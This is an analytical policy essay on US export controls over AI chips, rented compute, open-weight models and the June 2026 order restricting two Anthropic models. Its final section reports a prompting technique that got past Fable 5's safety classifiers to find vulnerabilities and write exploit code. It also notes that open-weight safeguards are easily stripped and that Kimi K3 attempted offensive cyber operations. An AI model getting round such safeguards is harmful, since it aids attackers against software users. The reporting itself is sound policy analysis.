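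Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States need no such licence. Their suppliers must instead send BIS a monthly report of each product, its TPP, the quantity, the destination and the companies involved. If Microsoft and a Malaysian company each build a data centre in Johor, for example, Microsoft's suppliers report their shipments, while the Malaysian company's suppliers must wait for permission. The distinction has some basis in security, because BIS can more easily punish an American parent for breaking the rules. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage in five markets, where local operators can't get the same treatment by improving their security.

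The United Arab Emirates has its own arrangement, under which chip exports need a licence from BIS unless every party to the transaction is on a list of entities approved in advance, according to Holland & Knight. The licence requirement dates from 2023, and the Emirates has since negotiated a large computing deal with Washington.

The rule also covers Chinese companies that design their own AI chips and have them made abroad. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, already had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted data-centre chip unless they could show that it wasn't. BIS has now removed some of the ways to show this when the designer has ties to China or other countries under licence requirements. A foundry or packaging company anywhere also needs a licence to transfer a restricted data-centre chip unless BIS recognises the designer as "approved" or "authorized".

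A chip designer can be authorized only if it is headquartered in Taiwan or a country in Group A:1 or A:5, which together include most close American allies. Israel is in neither group, so an Israeli designer needs approved status from BIS, and Holland & Knight expects those without it to face immediate disruption. BIS has abandoned the tiers for chip buyers, but its rule for chip designers still depends on a list of favoured countries.

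### The dispute over whether renting is exporting

For more than a decade, BIS held that selling computing time was not an export. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). As WilmerHale recounts, BIS reasoned that the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology, and the customer only sends in data and gets results back.

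The new rule attaches the licence requirement to the hardware rather than openly reversing that opinion. The strength of this legal argument depends on the transaction. BIS has a strong case when a seller ships chips to a data centre that it knows will serve Chinese companies, because the chips are actually exported and BIS has long controlled exports according to their intended use.

The argument is weaker when an operator finds a Chinese customer for chips it already has. BIS can point to the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use or end user. The operator could reply that it bought the chips to rent them out and is still doing so. If BIS can call each new customer a new end use, it is in effect licensing the service it said it did not regulate.

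BIS has the most difficulty with data centres that were serving Chinese companies before the rule and continue to do so, because they are neither shipping chips nor changing how they use them. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition a licence would lift in these cases. The rule warns such centres only that they may "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS's practical power is to block their next order of chips.

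Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority through the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend ECRA to controlled technology that foreign adversaries use through the cloud. The House passed the bill, but the Senate had not when NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* appeared in November 2026. BIS had lobbied for the bill, and opponents of the rule can argue that an agency would not ask for a power it already had. That argument isn't conclusive, since agencies also ask Congress to confirm powers that someone might challenge. But a court that doubted BIS's reading of ECRA would probably give some weight to both the lobbying and the earlier advisory opinions.

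The 2023 rule required a licence for chips sent abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China, and many companies took this to mean chips that the entity would receive. According to BIS, the phrase always included chips bought on a Chinese company's behalf, and chips in a data centre where such a company remotely used more than half the compute. BIS told companies that had broken the rule under this reading to report themselves.

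The wording gives BIS some support. If an operator in Malaysia builds a data centre under a contract with one Chinese company, which uses all of it, people would ordinarily say the chips were for that company. The history is much less favourable to BIS. In the notice accompanying its October 2023 chip rule, BIS wrote that China might use cloud rentals to undermine the controls and that it "continues to evaluate how it may approach this through a regulatory response". Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) interprets this as an admission that the controls did not cover rentals. BIS's May 2025 warning also suggests they did not, because it treated cloud training for Chinese companies as suspicious without calling it generally unlawful.

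Morrison Foerster describes BIS's account as "contestable". The account seems a reasonable reading of the phrase "for an entity" but a poor description of what BIS had told companies at the time. A company that relied on the earlier guidance would have a good argument that it lacked fair notice. A court may hear that argument if BIS tries to punish companies for old contracts, but is less likely to if BIS mainly uses the threat of punishment to make operators end them.

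The claim may already be affecting sales. NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia told buyers it would no longer sell to anyone who rented more than half of its chips to Chinese companies, the same proportion as in BIS's reading of the 2023 rule. Under the new rule, however, a large data centre can need a licence when Chinese customers rent a far smaller share. In a centre of 100,000 H100s, they would reach the threshold with less than 1 per cent of the compute.

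### Selling chips to China itself

While Washington was restricting rentals, it was also allowing some direct sales. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, which led to the case-by-case reviews that BIS began the next month. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- sales could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers;
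- shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States;
- an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, which then incurred a 25 per cent tariff on entering the country;
- Chinese buyers had to have procedures for screening users.

The US government approved ten buyers for Nvidia's H200 chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The H200 is two generations behind Rubin, Nvidia's leading family of chips. Nvidia also asked to sell Blackwell, the generation in between, but The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the administration never agreed.

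Few of the H200s seem to have reached their buyers. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries reporting by Reuters, about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had each received about 10,000. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but that figure covers the whole Hopper generation, which includes both the H100 and H200. On 17 November Kress told investors, without explaining why, that the company had stopped shipping such chips to China and had no plans to ship more.

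The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would have increased China's computing power by about 30 per cent, as measured by TPP. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, and Epoch AI's figures imply that all of China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. American policy would have allowed the chips in, subject to licences, but the Chinese government stopped them. Low sales in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that the American controls were strict.

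The sales are also hard to reconcile with the limit on rentals. An approved company could receive 10,000 H200s in China, where the United States could not easily inspect or retrieve them, while an operator in Norway needs a licence to let the same company use 800. The difference is partly due to timing, since BIS set the two policies ten months apart. BIS could also approve the Norwegian rental, because it reviews both kinds of application case by case. But if the aim is to be able to withdraw access later, renting out the chips in Norway is safer.

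Congress may soon write some chip limits into law. In early December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three bills in the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of AI chips to China, the Match Act would restrict chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to tell which country an exported chip has reached. Neither chamber had voted on the final package, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century. A president would find these limits harder to relax than the ones BIS relaxed for the H200.

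Another bill, the Gain AI Act, would have given American companies priority over buyers in China for AI chips. Nvidia, with White House backing, got it removed from the previous year's defence package. The H200 policy of January 2026 nevertheless included a version of the idea, requiring that exports not reduce supply to American customers. At a Senate hearing in December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, reminded Huang that he had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States.

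### Whom the limits exclude

The treatment of a company under these rules depends mostly on where it has its headquarters and where it wants the chips.

| Headquarters of the company | Buying advanced chips for use at home | Renting more than 12 million TPP abroad for its own use |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal, Poland, Japan | No licence | No licence |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Licence, case by case | No licence |
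| United Arab Emirates | Licence, unless all parties have advance approval | No licence |
| Vietnam, Saudi Arabia | Licence | No licence |
| China, Macau | Licence; case by case for H200-class chips | Licence, case by case |

The limit on rentals applies to companies from 22 embargoed countries and Macau. China is the main target, but the list also includes Cambodia, Haiti and the Central African Republic, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). These three countries are not competing to build frontier AI. They are on the list because the United States embargoes arms sales to them, and BIS used the same list for compute. Few of their companies are likely to want 758 H100s, so the limit probably affects them little for now.

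Because the test is where a company is headquartered, a Chinese company's German subsidiary counts as Chinese even if all its staff and customers are in Germany. A German company's Shanghai office does not count as Chinese, and it can rent compute in Frankfurt for its own work. BIS relies on the parent company to keep that compute from reaching a Chinese customer. This may be reasonable when the parent is a large manufacturer with a compliance department, but it is riskier when the parent is a small firm that anyone can buy or set up.

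The rules for allies are now much looser than those planned in 2025. Under that plan, a Portuguese company that wanted 100,000 H100s would have needed government assurances and a special status from BIS. It can now order them without a licence, provided that the data centre keeps Chinese and other restricted customers below the threshold. Portugal is freer to choose what to build, while the United States has given up quotas it could have used to ask for something in return and has less say over whether a friendly country trains a frontier model.

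Denying chips to rivals also requires different enforcement from a quota, under which BIS mainly had to count shipments to each country. BIS now depends on thousands of sellers and cloud operators to find out who owns their customers and whom those customers serve, and a determined buyer can hide behind intermediaries. The five-country licences reduce this problem where BIS considers it worst, but they also treat Singapore, a close security partner, as a diversion risk.

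American policy could still move towards national exclusivity. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the president has recently spoken of restricting the data centres that American companies operate abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow. Such a restriction would affect allies that rent from Microsoft or Amazon in Europe, and companies in Malaysia or Brazil whose easiest local source of advanced compute is now an American-owned data centre.

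## Whether published model weights can be restricted

Limits on chips and rented compute depend on suppliers being able to refuse particular customers. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't give allies access while excluding rivals, because anyone can download them. Even NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter in favour of open weights, concedes that developers can't control weights after releasing them. A government that wants exclusive access has to act before publication or restrict what people do with the weights afterwards.

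### How export law treats a published file

Under the EAR, software or technology counts as "published" once its owner has made it available to the public without restricting further distribution. Posting it on an open website is enough. The EAR generally stop applying at that point, so BIS cannot require a licence for later downloads, even from Iran or North Korea. Entry 4E091, the control on model weights that BIS has since deleted, likewise did not cover open-weight models, as the law firm Perkins Coie told clients.

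The Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and resell the work, so the weights are clearly published. A developer that offers a free download but forbids users to pass the file on has a weaker claim to the exclusion.

BIS could also narrow the exclusion, because it is part of the agency's own regulations. It did so in the late 1990s, when it treated posting encryption source code on the internet as an export, although anyone could send the same code abroad in a printed book. A similar exception for weights would let BIS prosecute an American who published a controlled model, but it would do little about the copies already on other people's machines.

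### Where a government can still act

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, accepts that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, but argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The plausible chokepoints are the developer before release, the services that host or run the model, the people who use it at home, and the chips it runs on.

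Before release, only the developer holds the weights, so a government can keep them from everyone else by stopping the developer from publishing them. It can also allow partial release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release in which a risk assessment and demonstrated safety decide how open a model should be. A developer might offer a risky model only over a network, or lend the weights to vetted researchers. But a government can restrict only the developers within its reach. An American licence requirement would not have stopped Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, from publishing Kimi K3, the model that alarmed Washington in July 2026.

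Chip sales give Washington a little influence over foreign developers. When BIS opened the way for H200-class chip exports to China in January 2026, it required cloud companies receiving the chips to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. BIS could similarly require recipients not to publish weights, but this would restrain only developers that needed the chips and feared losing the next shipment.

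Licensing the weights only to named recipients would preserve more exclusivity, but the model would no longer be open. According to Just Security, a national security law journal, developers would have to check each user's identity, "destroying the core of open access".

Once weights are published, the easiest targets for restriction are the websites that distribute them. The largest, Hugging Face, is based in the United States, and a court or agency could order it to remove a model. Tech Policy Press argues that mandatory safety reviews would mean little unless a government could ban models that failed them. The article also quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who gives the usual reply that published weights spread worldwide within minutes and that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. The largest models take longer to download, a little over two hours for a one-terabyte file at a gigabit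 a second, but that is still much less time than an agency would need to obtain an order. A site in another country could also keep offering the file.

Peng's point is strong for a model that is already public, but much weaker as an objection to review before release, when there are no copies abroad to download.

A government could more easily restrict companies that run open models for paying customers, because these companies have offices and bank accounts. Many users prefer these services to running the model themselves. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, an American service that passes users' requests to different models, sent 60 per cent of its American traffic, measured in tokens (fragments of text), to open-weight models in August 2026. Most of those models were Chinese. A ban on such services would push many businesses back to American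 closed models, but it would not affect a hostile intelligence agency with its own servers.

Restrictions on domestic use are meant to keep foreign models out of the country rather than keep American ones in. Governments can enforce them well in their own offices and fairly well among contractors, who can certify what they use. Enforcement across private business would be harder. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Cursor's customers have no easy way to see this. Regulators would also have to decide how much retraining turns a Chinese model into an American one.

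Adding a Chinese developer to the BIS Entity List would restrict what others may supply to it, such as chips and software, but would not by itself forbid anyone to download the models it gives away.

Compute is the last thing a government can withhold, but running one copy of a model takes little of it. The eight H200s needed to hold a one-terabyte model have a combined TPP of about 127,000, roughly 1 per cent of the new limit on rentals to Chinese companies. Compute limits could therefore stop a sanctioned state from running tens of thousands of copies of a stolen or published model, or from training it much further, but a criminal group that needs one copy for a few days can rent enough compute to run it.

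### What Washington has decided

The US government has so far chosen not to restrict the publication of American weights. In 2024 the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, warned that rival countries could use American models to improve their militaries and intelligence services. But it also expected open weights to strengthen cooperation with allies and help build relationships with developing countries, and feared that restrictions might prompt other states to close their own systems. The Biden administration decided to monitor the risks rather than limit release.

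The Trump administration has gone further in favour of open weights. In August 2026 it completed a framework under which developers voluntarily submit their strongest models for government testing before release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. American open models are exempt even if they have the same ability.

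The exemption for published weights is hard to defend on security grounds. If testers find a fault in a closed model after release, its developer can withdraw it or add a filter, but neither is possible once the weights are published. The exemption may make little difference while the strongest open models are some months behind the closed ones, because few would meet the hacking criterion, but it will matter if an American company publishes one that does.

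Chinese models have met more resistance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions over distillation after Moonshot released Kimi K3, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote that some Chinese technology companies would almost certainly be added to the Entity List.

The industry feared that such measures would expand into a general ban. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies signed the open-weights letter opposing such a ban, and OpenAI joined days later, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The signatories asked policymakers to treat distillation separately from theft. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that sufficiently capable open models could help users turn publicly available information into biological weapons, according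 to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when thousands of companies run their own models, while Anthropic sells access to models that nobody else can run. OpenAI's signature is more informative because, like Anthropic, it earns most of its revenue from closed models.

In August the White House left open weights off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security, as Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. By late November, however, a White House official was describing the administration's policy as "strong support" for open weights. The proposals still under discussion concern Chinese models. The Straits Times reports that the administration was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The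 Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security and China committees wanted to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open weights, and to give American developers of open models more computing resources.

The committees want an American alternative because, according to their November report, closed American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, and companies such as Airbnb value the freedom to adapt an open model. Uren finds the report's account of the security risks vague, since it mostly warns that ordinary testing might miss a problem. He is more persuaded by the commercial danger that cheap Chinese models will displace American ones. A subsidy would address that danger directly, whereas a ban would leave American businesses paying more. In early December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also urged lawmakers to preserve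 access to open weights, citing lower costs across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Whether weights are speech

If the US government required a licence to publish weights, a developer would probably sue under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts presume that a rule requiring permission before speaking, known as a prior restraint, is unconstitutional, but they are much more lenient about rules on dangerous products. So a court would first have to decide whether model weights, which are files of numbers, count as speech.

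The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government controlled encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption algorithm he called Snuffle. According to Lawfare, the State Department refused him permission to share either the source code or the academic paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and a federal district court held that both were speech.

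Bernstein's victory set less precedent than its reputation suggests. In 1999 a panel of the appeals court agreed with him, chiefly because the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants no prompt way to reach a judge. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before the court could rehear it. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the export rules were valid. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a judge in Washington had assumed that source code on a disk was speech and still upheld the export control. These cases support the view that source code can be speech, but they do not establish that the government may never require a license to export it.

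It is harder for a developer to argue that weights are speech than that source code is. Programmers write source code that other programmers can read, which was central to Bernstein's argument. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, and nobody can learn much by reading them. They look more like object code, the form of a program that a machine executes. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the EAR already treat object code differently from source code, and do not count giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. If weights resemble object code, the government can more easily argue that they are not speech, but it has a weaker argument that a laboratory exports them when it shows them to a French engineer in San Francisco.

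Developers can reply that researchers publish weights to communicate results and let others check them, and that a language model is a tool for producing speech. A second article in Lawfare defines such a model as one trained on a corpus of speech. Developers could therefore argue that rules aimed at language models must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which few laws survive. That argument seems right for a rule that singled out models for their political opinions, but less convincing for a rule that applied only to models able to break into computer networks, because that rule would concern what the software does. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that computer code was speech and still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

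A court would probably apply a similar intermediate standard to weights, requiring the government to show that its rule served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The government could meet that standard more easily for a model that gave novices real help with a biological weapon than for a general coding model with a Chinese equivalent that anyone could download. Its case would be weaker if it also required licenses to publish research papers, which are clearly speech.

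*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that, because it is uncertain whether weights are speech, any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections either way. The Supreme Court set out the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It required the censor to decide within a short, fixed time and then either issue the licence or go to court, where the censor carried the burden of proof. The court also had to rule promptly. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence merely because they dislike the applicant.

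For weights, this might mean that a developer submits its model and an agency has 30 days to test it. To stop publication, the agency would have to persuade a judge that the model gives specific dangerous help that no published model already gives. Under ordinary export licensing, by contrast, ECRA exempts BIS decisions from most of the usual judicial review of federal agencies, and BIS can impose a requirement by private letter without publishing its reasons. Congress would probably have to write a new procedure.

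Security officials could object that 30 days is too short to discover what a model can do after someone has retrained it, and that a wrong approval is permanent. This is a serious difficulty because the law of prior restraint assumes that the government can usually punish harmful speech afterwards, and punishing a developer would not retrieve the weights. Developers could object that even a quick review favours large companies with lawyers. A high capability threshold would spare most small developers, but delay would still burden those above it.

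### Insurance for countries outside the leading states

A country that builds no frontier models can keep a downloaded model in case it loses access to foreign ones. Suppose Chile's tax authority uses an American model over a network, and the US government orders the provider to stop serving foreigners. The authority loses access that day. If it also keeps an open-weight model on its own servers, it can continue working with that weaker model, which no foreign government can switch off. Fortune (2026) made this case for open models in June, after the American order against Anthropic. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers worldwide to use open weights to "control their fate", according to Lawfare.

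Governments are already building on published weights. The National Law Review reports that the Emirati K2 Think model is built on a model from Alibaba's Qwen family and that Singapore's SEA-LION switched to a Qwen base. South Korea apparently took a stricter view of independence, since it reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national programme for relying on components that others had trained.

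The insurance is limited because the country needs chips and engineers before the cut-off comes, its model will age while others improve, and it depends on someone else publishing the next one. Beijing proposed export controls on advanced models in October 2026. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights*, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw the draft as a sign that China might be moving away from its long support for open release. According to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the controls would not cover services offered over a network. Foreign customers could then keep using the strongest Chinese models but might no longer be able to have their own copies, which would put them in the same position as customers of American closed models.

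Some analysts think open weights were always weaker insurance than they looked. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that adopting Chinese open weights uncritically would replace one dependency with another. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the strategy of giving away weights so that customers buy the Chinese products around them to Huawei's strategy in telecoms. This is a fair warning about future upgrades, but relying on stored weights leaves a country less exposed than relying on a service. A supplier can end a service overnight, while a country that has stored the weights can keep running them and move to another supplier's chips or software in its own time.

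Hostile users also benefit from the fact that published weights can't be recalled. The Centre for Future Generations notes that they can remove an open model's safeguards with little effort, and in some cases they may not need to. A joint American and British government analysis, cited by Tech Policy Press, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The analysis also rated the leading Chinese models well behind the best American ones at these operations, which suggests that the weights already in circulation are dangerous, but less so than those of a published frontier model would be.

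A developer cannot publish weights for Chile and withhold them from North Korea. This problem is worst for the strongest models, which would give an excluded country the best protection and an attacker the most help. Developers could ease it somewhat by giving defenders several months to use a hosted version before publishing the weights. Chile would still get a model that nobody could take away, though an older one, and software companies would have had time to fix some of the flaws it could find.

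## The June 2026 order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models

A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, which it cannot do with published weights. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that night Anthropic shut off both for everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the US government had enforced export controls against access to an AI model. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

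### Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Three Anthropic models appear in accounts of the case, and some law firms confuse them in notes to clients. Mythos Preview came first, in April 2026. Anthropic shared it with a limited group of companies and institutions and, according to Fortune (2026), warned that its ability to find software vulnerabilities made it too risky to distribute more widely. The June order did not cover this model.

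Mythos 5 and Fable 5 followed on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Someone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have the hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

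HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the US government a preview before release, shortly after a 2 June executive order set up voluntary reviews of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

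### The letter of 12 June

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, three days after the launch. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints its account. The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before it exported, re-exported or transferred either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", wherever they were. The requirement would last until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. He did not say why the restriction was necessary.

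Lutnick was using an is-informed letter, which BIS had previously sent mainly to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the EAR's definition of a foreign person covers organisations incorporated outside the United States and people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. News reports that the order reserved the models for US citizens were therefore slightly wrong. A German with a green card in Boston could have kept using Fable 5, but a German colleague on a temporary work visa could not.

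The letter also restricted destinations. As worded, it would have required Anthropic to get a licence to serve an American citizen using Fable 5 in Paris, because the model's answers would have gone to France.

### From a nationality rule to a general shutdown

Anthropic closed the models to Americans too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that Commerce did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans.

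An order limited to foreign territory would have been easier to follow. A provider can block foreign network addresses and payment cards, although some users will disguise their location. But that data doesn't show a user's nationality. Anthropic was already keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, but a record of someone's questions doesn't show their nationality either. Even a passport check would have wrongly excluded green-card holders.

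Business customers would have been even harder to check. A company may have one account for hundreds of staff, and a software firm may build the model into a product whose users have no account with Anthropic. Each of these firms would have had to check its own staff or users and report back. Anthropic could perhaps have kept serving a few American organisations that could certify everyone with access, but it could not have arranged this on a Friday evening. Anthropic never released a version with nationality checks. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* corrected its own earlier report that Fable 5 had returned with such checks on 18 June.

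The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including those working inside the United States. Rozenshtein warned that barring them could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government. He thought such a rule would, over time, make it very difficult for American laboratories to hire foreign talent.

### The dispute over the safeguards

Because Lutnick gave no reasons, the government's case is known only from officials' posts, anonymous briefings and Anthropic's replies. Most of it concerns a report by researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of compute. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

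David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's lead AI official, gave the fullest account from the government's side. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that he said officials told Anthropic about the bypass and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it a minor risk and refused to fix it. Sacks said the bypass gave users something close to a working cyber weapon, and he described the export controls as a reluctant step against a company that had put its consumer product before safety.

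Anthropic denied that the technique was dangerous. In its June statement, the company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the flaws were minor and already known. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration code, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models.

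Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models it had tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The government published no tests of its own. About 100 cybersecurity professionals also signed an open letter saying that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews.

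The repair gives Sacks some support. Within about two weeks, under pressure in June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It could presumably have agreed to do this when officials first asked. It had refused, arguing that the behaviour was harmless and that blocking it would inconvenience legitimate users, and the new classifier does interrupt ordinary coding and debugging more often.

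Neither account explains why the remedy was to exclude foreigners. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, and the order left Americans free to use Fable 5 with the bypass still in place. Lutnick's choice makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about foreign intelligence services, or if export law was the only tool they could use quickly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* suggests the second explanation, arguing that an administration unwilling to make broader AI safety rules may have no option except private orders to single companies.

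### The reports of Chinese access

Officials also had a complaint about Mythos that fits an export control better. In the days after the order, Semafor reported, citing one unnamed person, that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The source did not say which group or how it had gained access.

The Washington Post then published a more detailed account, relayed in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *미 정부, 미토스 사전사용 명단서 ‘중국 연계 의혹’ 한국 통신사 확인해*. Some weeks before the order, Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations that would receive early access to a new version of Mythos, and the government approved it. Anthropic later gave access to about 50 more organisations but did not name them to officials for several days. They included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic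 quickly revoked the company's access, but White House officials told the Post that the affair had badly damaged their trust in Anthropic.

Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any ties to China. The Tom's Hardware article on SoylentNews reports that SK Telecom had about $1.9 million in Chinese revenue in 2024 and has a staff of seven there. American concern apparently centred on its parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have large Chinese interests in semiconductors and energy. But SK hynix, the group's memory-chip maker, received Mythos in the same expansion, and nobody has reported that officials objected to that.

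The original allegation seems to have become less serious as more details emerged. By 26 June, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described its own earlier story as one about partners "too closely linked to China", probably meaning the Korean company. A partner that Anthropic admitted and then removed is much less serious than an intrusion by Chinese spies. No public evidence shows that anyone in China used Mythos 5. The Post's account gives the government a fair complaint that it wasn't kept informed, but officials could have addressed that by requiring approval for each new partner, and it gave them no reason to stop the public using Fable 5.

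Some observers suspected a political motive. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks said that dispute had nothing to do with the order, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as vindicating the Pentagon. The Cato Institute argued that if the administration thought such restrictions lawful and necessary, it should have applied them to other laboratories' comparable models too. Anthropic's tests, if accurate, would strengthen that argument, because most of the models that reproduced the demonstration stayed on the market, including a Chinese one.

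### Whether answering a prompt is an export

An analysis on Mondaq by the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence for an item subject to the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Both powers apply to exports and similar transfers, so the government had to show that something left Anthropic's possession when a foreigner used its models.

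If an engineer in Lyon asks Fable 5 to translate a contract, Anthropic might be exporting the model's weights, the translation, or the use of the model itself.

Rozenshtein argues that the weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers while the engineer reads the translation. A control on weights would have applied only to foreign employees who worked directly with the weights. Commerce did not rely on entry 4E091, its unenforced control on weights.

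The model's answer does cross the border. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and Rozenshtein suggests that working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify if the EAR already control the attack software. A translated contract plainly does not qualify. This theory could support an order to withhold certain kinds of answers from foreigners, but Fable 5's safeguards already aimed to withhold those answers from everyone. To extend the theory to a ban on all answers, Commerce would have had to show that the safeguards were failing badly, which Anthropic disputed. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter named the two models but no category of output.

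Only use of the model remains as a possible export, and the government's own past statements weigh against treating it as one. In its cloud-computing opinions, BIS had found that remote use of software, like renting computing time, was not an export. In a 2016 rule, it added that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release of it. The engineer in Lyon learns nothing about Fable 5's weights or design from using the model.

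Commerce's best reply is that some of the technology does leak out through distillation, which Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to something like the source code. The comparison is persuasive for a user who asks a few questions, but less so for an organisation that sends millions of them to copy the model. A narrower order could have targeted that practice.

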